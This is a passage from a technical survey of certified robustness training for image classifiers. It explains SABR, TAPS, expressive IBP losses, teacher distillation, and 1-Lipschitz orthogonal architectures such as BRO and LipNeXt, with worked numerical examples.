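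### SABR: a small box around an attack point

SABR, which stands for small adversarial bounding regions, reduces this overestimate by applying IBP to only a small part of the ball. For each training image, Müller and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run PGD to find a point x_adv in the ball where the loss is high.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move x_adv to the nearest point x_c at which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε − τ. The box of radius τ around x_c then lies inside the ball.
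4. Compute IBP bounds over this small box and put them into the cross-entropy loss.

The one-input network used earlier to compare bounds shows the effect. Its margin is m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 0.25, at x = −1, but IBP over the whole range gives −0.75. Suppose the attack finds x = −1. With λ = 0.5, the small box runs from −1 to 0 and the IBP bound equals the true minimum of 0.25. With λ = 0.75, the box runs from −1 to 0.5 and the bound drops to −0.25. With λ = 1, the box covers the whole range and the bound is −0.75.

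The attack may also fail. If PGD starts at x = 0.5, where the margin is flat, the gradient is zero and the point never moves. With λ = 0.25, the small box runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and IBP gives a bound of 0.75, although the true minimum over the full range is 0.25. The training loss is then lower than the worst-case loss, and a loss for which this can happen is called unsound.

Shrinking the box often reduces the error more than proportionally. A ReLU neuron whose input interval has centre −1 and radius 0.5 is always inactive, so it outputs 0. If the radius triples to 1.5, the output can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Trained networks tend to have more inactive neurons than active ones. Müller and colleagues prove that, under that kind of imbalance, the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with its input radius.

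### TAPS and STAPS: IBP first, then an attack

TAPS, introduced by Mao and colleagues in 2023, splits the network instead of the ball. Melis and colleagues describe it as IBP training for the first part and adversarial training for the second. IBP computes a box B that contains every output the first part can produce. PGD then searches B, once for each wrong class, for the point where the second part gives the smallest logit difference. Writing m̂_j for the smallest difference it finds, the loss is

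L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−m̂_j)).

The two stages err in opposite directions. B contains points that the first part never produces, so the minimum difference over B can be too low. PGD can miss that minimum, so its answer can be too high. Suppose the true minimum is 0.8, the minimum over B is 0.2 and PGD finds 0.6. The estimate is then closer to the true minimum than the exact minimum over B or the IBP bound, which is 0.2 or lower. The errors may not cancel this well, and m̂_j can be above or below the true value.

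The point that PGD finds is inside the box B, and the sides of B depend on the weights of the first part of the network. TAPS therefore needs a rule for passing the gradient from the point to the sides of B, so that both parts can be trained together.

STAPS applies the same procedure to SABR's small box instead of the whole ball. This reduces the error that IBP accumulates in the first part of the network, but it requires another attack to place the box.

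### Weighted sums of the two bounds

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a much simpler combination works as well. Their MTL-IBP (for multi-task learning) takes a weighted sum of the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP.

CC-IBP (for convex combination) averages the logit differences first and then computes the loss. With m̲_j for the IBP lower bound,

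L_CC = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−[(1 − α) m_j(x_adv) + α m̲_j])).

A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses. All three methods use α to balance the attack's underestimate of the worst-case loss against IBP's overestimate.

For a training image with only one relevant wrong class, an attack might find a logit difference of 1.0 when the IBP bound is −4.0 and the true minimum is 0.8. The worst-case loss is then ln(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.371, but this value isn't available during training.

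| α | Mixed difference in CC-IBP | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss | Exp-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.327 | 0.350 | 0.321 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.684 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 | −1.50 | 1.701 | 2.166 | 1.122 |
| 1 | −4.00 | 4.018 | 4.018 | 4.018 |

At α = 0.01, all three losses are below 0.371 and so underestimate the worst case. At α = 0.1, they all overestimate it. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for any convex loss function, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as high as the CC-IBP loss for the same α.

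With α = 0.01 for both losses in this example, a small improvement in the IBP bound lowers the MTL-IBP loss about 3.5 times as much as the CC-IBP loss. MTL-IBP includes the IBP loss itself, which remains steep as long as the bound is negative, whereas the slope of the CC-IBP loss depends on the mixed difference, which is already well above zero. This may be why MTL-IBP needs a smaller α at 2/255, where De Palma uses 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP.

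### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues noticed that SABR and the weighted sums share a property, which they call expressivity. A family of losses L_α is expressive if it meets these conditions for every image:

- L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_IBP for every α from 0 to 1;
- L_α is continuous in α and never decreases as α increases;
- L_0 = L_adv and L_1 = L_IBP.

SABR fits the definition with α = λ, because a box of zero radius is the attack point and a box of full radius is the whole ball. The older mixture of ordinary loss and IBP loss doesn't fit, because with κ = 1 it equals the loss on the original image, which can be lower than L_adv.

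The definition does not fix α. Training with a very small α is close to adversarial training and produces a network that is hard to certify even with a complete verifier. A large α produces a network that IBP can certify, but with lower standard accuracy. De Palma and colleagues recommend choosing α to suit the verifier that will be used on the finished network. A more precise verifier can compensate for looser bounds, so it allows a smaller α.

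De Palma's training settings depend heavily on the perturbation radius. Between 2/255 and 8/255, he raises α from 0.01 to 0.5 for CC-IBP and λ from 0.01 to 0.7 for SABR. At the smaller radius, λ = 0.01 gives a box extending only a fiftieth of a brightness level from its centre. These settings are consistent with the limits of branch and bound, which can settle many images at 2/255 with little help from the training loss but far fewer at 8/255.

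De Palma and colleagues argue that a certified training method's success depends on its expressivity, and that the exact formula matters less. Their main evidence is that, once they had tuned α, three very simple losses matched or outperformed more elaborate methods. They also found that, for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, approximating the worst-case loss more closely doesn't necessarily give a better network. This counts against the original reason for SABR and TAPS, which was to estimate the worst-case loss more accurately.

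The argument gives weaker support to the claim that expressivity is necessary. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned every method with the same budget, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP with a κ mixture remained competitive at 8/255, though neither loss is expressive. The expressive losses had the advantage at 2/255. The formal definition also matches practice only loosely. At 2/255, De Palma runs the training attack over a ball 2.1 times as large as the one to be certified. An attack point outside the original ball can have a higher loss than any point inside it, so L_adv is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

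### An unsound loss and a sound certificate

None of this affects the validity of the final certificates. After training, a separate verifier takes the network and a test image and computes bounds over the whole ball of radius ε around the image. If these bounds prove that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball, the certificate is valid regardless of how the network was trained. An unsound training loss can result in a network with few certified images, but it can't produce a false certificate.

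Even a sound training loss would not replace verification after training, because it is computed on training images, not test images, and with weights that later training steps change. To certify robustness, Melis and colleagues run AutoAttack and then α,β-CROWN on each test image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

A low value of an unsound loss may mean that the network is robust or that the attack has missed the worst point, so the loss is a poor guide to which version of the network to keep. Melis and colleagues average the weights from different stages of training instead of picking the version with the lowest loss.

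### CC-Dist: matching a teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, but they are more accurate than certifiable ones on both original and attacked images. Two methods published in 2026 are designed to transfer some of that accuracy to certifiable networks through knowledge distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network. Both use an adversarially trained teacher with fixed weights and the same architecture as the student.

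In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student imitates the teacher's features, which are the activations just before the last affine layer. The network usual for CIFAR-10 has 512 of them. Let t_i be the teacher's i-th feature on the original image and h_i(x′) the student's on a perturbed one. Ideally, training would limit the largest squared distance between the two sets of features over the whole ball, but computing that is as hard as computing the worst-case loss. De Palma therefore mixes the attack and IBP in the same way as CC-IBP. If IBP bounds the student's feature between h̲_i and h̄_i, the mixed interval runs from

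l_i = (1 − α) h_i(x_adv) + α h̲_i  to  u_i = (1 − α) h_i(x_adv) + α h̄_i,

and the distillation term is

R = Σ_i max[ (l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)² ].

The complete loss is L_CC + βR, with β equal to 5 divided by the number of features.

Suppose the teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's feature at the attack point is 0.8 and the IBP bounds are 0 and 3. With α = 0, the feature contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to R. With α = 0.01, the interval is [0.792, 0.822] and the contribution is 0.043. With α = 0.5, the interval is [0.4, 1.9] and the contribution is 0.81. With α = 1, the contribution is 4. The distillation term thus behaves like an expressive loss. Because the last layer is affine, the mixed logit differences in CC-IBP are an affine function of the l_i and u_i, so both parts of the loss depend on the same quantities.

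At 2/255, adding the distillation term to CC-IBP raised certified accuracy by an average of 0.92 percentage points over six training runs, and also raised standard accuracy. At 8/255, it raised standard accuracy, but the difference in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

De Palma also varied parts of the method at 2/255. With a teacher trained only on unperturbed images, certified accuracy was 2.08 points lower, which was worse than having no teacher. Matching the activations one affine layer earlier reduced it by 1.49 points, and computing the teacher's features on the attacked image instead of the original reduced it by 0.45. Each figure compares single training runs, and De Palma tuned the settings on the test images, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The larger ones support the view that a robust teacher is essential.

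### AD-CERT: matching a teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT (adversarial distillation for certification) by Melis and colleagues leaves the IBP loss as it is and changes only the attack loss. The softmax function turns a network's logits into ten probabilities that add up to 1. Write P_T(x) for the teacher's probabilities on the original image and P_S(x_adv) for the student's on an image that PGD has perturbed against the student. The loss is

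L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) KL(P_T(x) ‖ P_S(x_adv)) + α L_IBP,

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i/Q_i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the student, the first term is ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. AD-CERT is therefore MTL-IBP with softer labels. Melis and colleagues use an α of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

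With the teacher's softer labels, the divergence is smallest at a finite margin, whereas the ordinary cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the correct logit moves infinitely far above the others, so training with it always pushes the margin wider. If the teacher gives a picture of a horse 0.7 for "horse" and 0.2 for "deer", the best difference between the student's logits for those classes is ln(0.7/0.2), about 1.25. If the student already gives "horse" 0.9 on the attacked image, training would raise this probability further under the ordinary label, but lower it towards 0.7 under the teacher's.

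Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP. A finite target may also reduce the conflict between the attack term and the IBP term, because larger margins tend to require larger weights, which widen the intervals. Melis and colleagues don't test this second explanation.

The first term isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT isn't formally expressive. In practice, α has a similar effect. Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

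### Logits or features

AD-CERT distils on probabilities computed from the logits, while CC-Dist distils on the features. Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher, software, verifier and settings. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.40 percentage points higher at 2/255 and 1.05 points higher at 8/255, while CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy at both radii. Much of the gap at 2/255 comes from an unusually low score for CC-Dist, 4.80 points below De Palma's own result.

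This comparison doesn't isolate the choice between logits and features, because the methods differ in other ways. Only CC-Dist includes IBP bounds in its distillation term. It also keeps the correct labels in its loss and adds the teacher as an extra term, whereas AD-CERT replaces the labels in its attack term with the teacher's probabilities. CC-Dist averages logit differences, while AD-CERT averages losses. Both methods used settings that Melis and colleagues had chosen for AD-CERT, although the most important of these matched De Palma's.

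Some of their other experiments change less at a time:

| What Melis and colleagues changed | Radius | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Added a term that matches the teacher on unperturbed images too | 2/255 | certified accuracy 0.84 points lower |
| The same | 8/255 | certified accuracy 0.41 points lower |
| Used a teacher trained without attacks | 8/255 | certified accuracy 0.48 points lower |
| Gave the teacher the attacked image | 8/255 | certified accuracy 0.82 points lower |
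| Removed IBP, then matched features and labels instead of probabilities | 2/255 | accuracy under attack 0.07 points lower |
| The same | 8/255 | accuracy under attack 4.15 points lower |

The rows without IBP come closest to testing logits against features. The choice made almost no difference to robustness against attacks at 2/255, but matching probabilities preserved more of the teacher's robustness at 8/255. These networks were not trained for certification, however, so the results give no certified accuracy for either choice. The networks that matched features also matched labels, while the others matched only probabilities.

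De Palma's own comparison gave the opposite result. He kept the CC-IBP loss and the teacher fixed, and replaced the feature term with a divergence between the teacher's and the student's logit differences. This lowered certified accuracy by 0.95 points at 2/255 and 0.32 points at 8/255. However, he distilled on logits differently from AD-CERT, because his student's logit differences already included the IBP bounds, which AD-CERT deliberately keeps out of the distillation term.

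Neither set of results shows that logits or features are better in general. A direct test would use AD-CERT's loss with IBP kept separate and replace only the divergence with a distance between features on the attacked image. The benefit of the teacher's probabilities over ordinary labels is also less certain than the single-run comparisons suggest. Melis and colleagues report that, over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT's average certified accuracy was 0.73 points higher than MTL-IBP's, but MTL-IBP's results varied between runs by about 0.9 points.

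## Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm

The verifiers described so far compute, for each image, how much a perturbation can change the network's outputs. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant bounds that change for all images at once, so certifying an image requires only its margin.

A function f is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

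In a 1-Lipschitz network, an attacker who moves the image by 0.2 moves the vector of ten logits by at most 0.2.

The attacker wants to lower the correct logit and raise another. If the correct logit falls by a and the other rises by b, the logit vector moves by at least √(a² + b²), so a perturbation of length ε allows only a² + b² ≤ ε². Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal ε/√2, which shrinks the difference by √2ε. The difference between any two logits is therefore √2-Lipschitz, and the margin stays positive as long as √2ε is smaller than the margin. This gives

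certified radius = margin / √2,

or margin / (√2L) for a network with Lipschitz constant L.

A margin of 0.30 certifies a radius of 0.212, so the image counts as certified at 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282). Certification at the three customary radii requires margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

One forward pass gives the logits and therefore the radius, so certifying the whole test set takes about as long as classifying it. However, the method is incomplete because it assumes that the margin falls at the greatest permitted rate in every direction. An image whose margin falls more slowly may be robust well beyond its certified radius.

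A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2, which dropped to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

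### Why multiplying layer constants can be loose

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. If one layer enlarges distances by a factor of at most a and the next by at most b, the two together enlarge them by at most ab. The constant of an affine layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The constant of a ReLU layer is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the certificate.

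The product can be far too high. Consider two layers with the matrices

diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2).

The first matrix doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second matrix undoes both changes. Together they are the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. The certified radius from this bound is a quarter of what the true constant would give. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound would be about a million, while the true constant would still be 1. The product bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

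Scaling every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still leave the bound for the whole network loose. The matrices diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1) each have a constant of 1, but their product halves every vector. The certificate is still computed with a constant of 1, while the margins are half as large as they could be.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which implies ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so W preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound and the true Lipschitz constant of a stack of them are both 1.

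Some layers have fewer outputs than inputs, such as the last one, which reduces hundreds of features to ten logits. The weight matrix W of such a layer must map some nonzero vectors to zero. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that if WWᵀ = I, the matrix still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it preserves the length of some vectors and never increases the length of any.

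### Activations that preserve length

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it often reduces it. For example, it maps both (3, −4) and (3, −1) to (3, 0), so the distance between them falls from 3 to 0. After many layers, much of the difference between two images may be lost, which shrinks the margins.

Taking absolute values turns (3, −4) into (3, 4), which still has length 5. MinMax, also called MaxMin, groups the neurons into pairs and sorts each pair, which reorders the values without changing the vector's length. Both functions also preserve the length of gradients, so the loss signal doesn't fade as it passes back through the layers. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues with showing in 2019 that combining orthogonal layers with this sorting makes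 the product bound tight.

### Computing an orthogonal matrix from a free one

Gradient descent changes each weight without regard to the others, so an ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. Many methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix V and compute the layer's weights W from it. Four of them work as follows, with A = V − Vᵀ.

| Layer | Weights W | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | a matrix inverse |
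| SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | a series, cut off after some terms |
| LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V | an inverse square root, found by Newton's method |
| BRO (block reflector orthogonal) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | the inverse of a smaller matrix |

The matrix A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so in two dimensions it has one free parameter, a. The Cayley formula then gives a rotation by 2 arctan(a) radians, and SOC gives a rotation by a radians. No finite a makes 2 arctan(a) equal to π, so the Cayley formula can't produce a half turn. Luo and colleagues give the general rule that the formula can't produce any orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some vector.

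SOC can produce any rotation, but the result is exactly orthogonal only with the full exponential series. If A is the 2 × 2 skew-symmetric matrix with off-diagonal entries ±1, stopping the series at A²/2 gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by a factor of 1.118, so a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be wrong. Stopping at the fifth power reduces the factor to 1.0009.

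LOT keeps the directions of V and sets all its singular values to 1, which gives the orthogonal matrix closest to V. For example, it turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Newton's method sometimes failed to produce an orthogonal matrix even with 64-bit numbers, such as when training started from a common random initialisation instead of the identity.

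BRO avoids such approximations. Its formula needs no series or iteration, so W is exactly orthogonal apart from rounding. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3). V has fewer columns than rows because, if it were square and invertible, W would always be −I and training couldn't change it. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because it can only reverse directions or keep them, but a stack of layers can combine many such reflections.

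### Orthogonal convolutions

Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small kernel of weights at every position. Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't generally make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring patches of the image overlap.

Cayley, LOT and BRO layers solve this with a Fourier transform over the positions. If the image wraps round at its edges, a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, acting only on the channels (the values stored at each position). The layer makes each matrix orthogonal and transforms the result back. Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros first, so that opposite edges don't mix, and crop the output afterwards. Cropping can slightly reduce the ℓ2 norm but can't increase it, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz.

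SOC avoids the Fourier transform, but each further term in its series requires another convolution. BCOP, an older method, builds a kernel of the desired size by combining small orthogonal kernels that each span two neighbouring positions. Boissin and colleagues extend BCOP to convolutions that skip positions to shrink the image. They prove that when the kernel is as wide as the step between positions, so that the patches don't overlap, flattening the kernel into one matrix and making that matrix orthogonal is enough to make the convolution orthogonal.

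### Layers that are nearly orthogonal

Other layers guarantee a constant of at most 1 without requiring orthogonality. AOL (almost orthogonal layer) divides each column of V by a number computed from the whole matrix:

W = V D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and D_ii = Σ_j |VᵀV|_ij.

Suppose V has the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, but they aren't perpendicular. The entries in each row of VᵀV sum to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so AOL divides both columns by √1.6. The resulting matrix W has singular values 1 and 0.5, whereas LOT would make both 1. If the columns are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of VᵀV are 0 and AOL gives an orthogonal matrix.

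CPL (convex potential layer) builds the activation into the layer:

x ↦ x − (2/‖V‖²) Vᵀ ReLU(Vx + b),

where ‖V‖ is the largest singular value of V. At any given input, each ReLU is either on or off, so the layer's matrix of derivatives is I − (2/‖V‖²) VᵀSV, where S is diagonal with ones for the active neurons and zeros for the others. The eigenvalues of VᵀSV lie between 0 and ‖V‖², so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz. SLL, which takes its name from semidefinite programming, has the same form but replaces the single number ‖V‖² with a diagonal matrix like the one in AOL, which scales each neuron separately.

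In one dimension, with V = 1 and b = 0, the CPL formula becomes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. ReLU alone maps every negative input to zero, but combining it with a copy of the input gives −|x|, which preserves the input's length. This fits a 2025 result by Murari and colleagues, described by Brau and colleagues. It shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU, which add each layer's input to its output, can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region.

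AOL, CPL and SLL layers need not be orthogonal when training starts, but they tend to be nearly orthogonal by the end. This may partly explain why the choice of layer makes only a moderate difference. When Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same general architecture, certified accuracy at 36/255 differed by less than two percentage points. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because memory limits meant they could use only two LOT layers, compared with twelve BRO layers.

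### Penalising an estimated constant

GloRo, introduced in 2021, leaves the weights unrestricted, estimates the network's Lipschitz constant L during training and includes it in the loss. It adds an eleventh output,

f_⊥(x) = (highest logit other than the predicted class's) + √2Lε,

and trains with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on all eleven. The predicted class scores above f_⊥ exactly when the margin exceeds √2Lε, in other words when the certificate succeeds. Training can therefore reduce the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing L.

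Power iteration estimates the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most, and then measures how much W stretches it. LiResNet, a residual architecture from 2023, estimates a constant for each of its blocks this way and penalises the product of these constants.

Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below. For diag(2, 1.9) and a starting vector with two equal entries, the first estimate is 1.951. Since the certificate divides by L, stopping there would make the certified radius 2.5% too large. Brau and colleagues point out that Gram iteration approaches the value from above, so it gives a safe bound even if it stops early.

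### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal matrices themselves

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) introduced an architecture that stores orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from a free matrix V with a formula. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and training moves along this surface.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An ordinary step X − ηG would leave the surface. Hu and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that rotates X:

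S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,  X_new = X exp(−(η/2) S).

The matrix S is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. In practice, the optimiser Adam sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients. The full algorithm printed in the paper omits the operation that makes the update skew-symmetric. Implementations need to restore it, because the exponential may otherwise not be orthogonal.

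#### Truncating the exponential

Computing an exact matrix exponential for every layer at every step would take too long. But large networks train with small learning rates, so the matrix A in exp(A) is usually close to zero and a few terms of the series are enough. The method chooses the number of terms from the size of A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

| Size of A | Approximation of exp(A) |
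|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | the same, plus A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | the same, plus A³/6 + A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | the exact exponential |

SOC uses the same series, but for the whole weight matrix, where A may be large. In LipNeXt, A describes only the change made in one training step. For a two-dimensional rotation through 0.03 radians, the shortest approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so these errors add up, and after 10,000 such steps the matrix would lengthen vectors by about 0.1%.

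Hu and colleagues therefore restore exact orthogonality at the end of every epoch. They compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values, and replace X with UVᵀ, the orthogonal matrix closest to X. LOT also computes the closest orthogonal matrix, but has to do so throughout training.

Hu and colleagues also adapt Lookahead, a technique that stabilises training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. A plain average would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn multiplies the length of every vector by 0.71. They instead go back to the earlier matrix and apply half of the accumulated rotation, which in this example gives an eighth of a turn.

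Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.9 points lower without the repair at the end of each epoch and 0.8 points lower without Lookahead. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so these differences are only weak evidence.

#### Shifts in place of convolutions

An orthogonal matrix applied to the channels at each position doesn't move information between positions. Networks often use depthwise convolutions for that, applying a separate small kernel to each channel. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that, if the image wraps round at its edges, a convolution on one channel preserves the ℓ2 norm if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign.

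A single-channel convolution with a small kernel can preserve all lengths only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero entry. A linear map that preserves all lengths also preserves right angles. Two images that each contain a single bright pixel, in different places, are perpendicular as vectors, so their outputs must be perpendicular too. These outputs are shifted copies of the kernel. If a one-dimensional kernel had several non-zero entries, shifting one copy could line up its first non-zero entry with the last non-zero entry of the other. The non-zero entries would overlap only there, so the dot product would be the product of two non-zero numbers and the copies would not be perpendicular. The same argument works in two dimensions if the entries are taken in reading order.

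The argument requires the kernel to be small enough that the copies don't meet again on the other side of the image. A 3 by 3 kernel on a 32 by 32 image meets this condition. But Hu and colleagues state the theorem for kernels of any size, and in that form it's false. For example, on a row of four pixels that wraps round, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves length even though it has four non-zero entries. Their proof mistakenly treats an inequality as an equality. The error doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts preserve length whether or not the theorem holds.

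Since a length-preserving depthwise convolution of normal size can only shift, LipNeXt has no spatial kernels to learn. Each block does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, the same for all channels, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, and the same share to the right, up and down. The other three quarters stay in place.
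4. It multiplies by Rᵀ and by another orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

The matrix R lets each block shift different combinations of channels. Without the shifts, R and Rᵀ would cancel. Together, steps 2 to 4 are equivalent to an orthogonal convolution that mixes channels and has a cross-shaped 3 by 3 kernel, although the network never computes them as a convolution.

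The theorem explains why shifts preserve length, but only experiments can show whether they are enough to recognise objects. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% for the full design and 62.2% with no shifts. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because no channel then retains the original positions. Wrapping round at the edges worked slightly better than filling with zeros when the network had the learned numbers from step 1, but worse without them. This supports the explanation that a border of zeros helps the network locate the edges.

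The activation in step 5 generalises MinMax. For two values x₁ and x₂, the larger is (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 and the smaller is (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2. Sorting a pair is therefore the same as rotating it by 45°, taking one absolute value and rotating back. Since the orthogonal matrices around the activation can learn these rotations, taking the absolute value of half the channels is as expressive as MinMax.

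After the last block, LipNeXt reduces each channel to its Euclidean length over all positions, which is also a 1-Lipschitz operation. The design borrows from transformers but doesn't use their attention layers. Attention multiplies one function of the input by another, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

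### Which boundaries a 1-Lipschitz network can fit

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't make it less able to classify, though researchers have often assumed it does. An ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody knows its value. Dividing all the logits by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, because the highest logit stays the highest.

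They also prove a more general result for two classes, where a single score is positive for one class and negative for the other. If each class occupies a closed region, some 1-Lipschitz function has the right sign everywhere, however intricate the boundary. One such function is the signed distance, which is the distance to the boundary with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. With a single score, the certified radius is the score's absolute value, so the signed distance certifies every image right up to the boundary.

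Their experiments support the claim. A 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise. A small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they tuned the loss for accuracy.

However, fitting a boundary doesn't guarantee useful certificates. Dividing the logits by L also divides the margins by L, so if L is large, the certified radii are small. To certify every image at radius ε, the classes must be at least 2ε apart, and the network must learn a boundary that runs between them, including for new images.

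The theory also only partly covers practical networks. The proof that actual networks can approximate these functions uses layers limited in other norms, not the ℓ2-orthogonal layers that Béthune and colleagues train. Brau and colleagues add that researchers have proved such results only for networks with one output, while a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten.

### Losses that trade accuracy against margin

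A 1-Lipschitz network can't keep reducing the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, so its loss stays above zero and training has to choose which images get large margins. The usual loss controls this choice with a temperature T and an offset ξ:

loss = −T ln p, where p is the correct class's softmax probability after subtracting ξ from its logit and dividing all logits by T.

The gradient shows the effect. With only two classes, the loss pushes the margin m upwards with strength 1/(1 + exp((m − ξ)/T)).

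| Margin | T = 1, ξ = 0 | T = 0.1, ξ = 0 | T = 0.1, ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (misclassified) | 0.574 | 0.953 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| 0.6 | 0.354 | 0.002 | 0.119 |

At T = 1, an image with a comfortable margin gets over half as much training effort as a misclassified one. At T = 0.1, training concentrates on the misclassified image, which favours standard accuracy. An offset of 0.4, the margin needed at radius 72/255, shifts effort back to images that are correctly classified but not yet certified at that radius.

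At very high temperatures, training maximises the average margin, with misclassified images given negative margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, the resulting classifier has an error close to 50%. They suggest that 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for low accuracy partly because people leave the temperature at its default of 1.

Chiron and colleagues show that temperature and the Lipschitz constant are interchangeable during training, since dividing the logits by T has the same effect as allowing a constant of 1/T. Rescaling the logits after training does not change the certified radius, because the margin and L change by the same factor. The scale used during training, however, affects what the network learns. In one of their experiments, networks gave the most reliable probabilities when trained with a constant of about 32, whereas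 the best scaling factor for a network already trained with a constant of 1 was only about 1.85.

EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), the loss that LipNeXt uses, adapts the offset to each image. Lai and colleagues say it adjusts the logits of all the wrong classes, but Brau and colleagues describe an offset that depends on the class in second place. GloRo's extra output is tied to whichever class is currently second, whereas a loss that adjusts every wrong class also guards against others that might move into second place.

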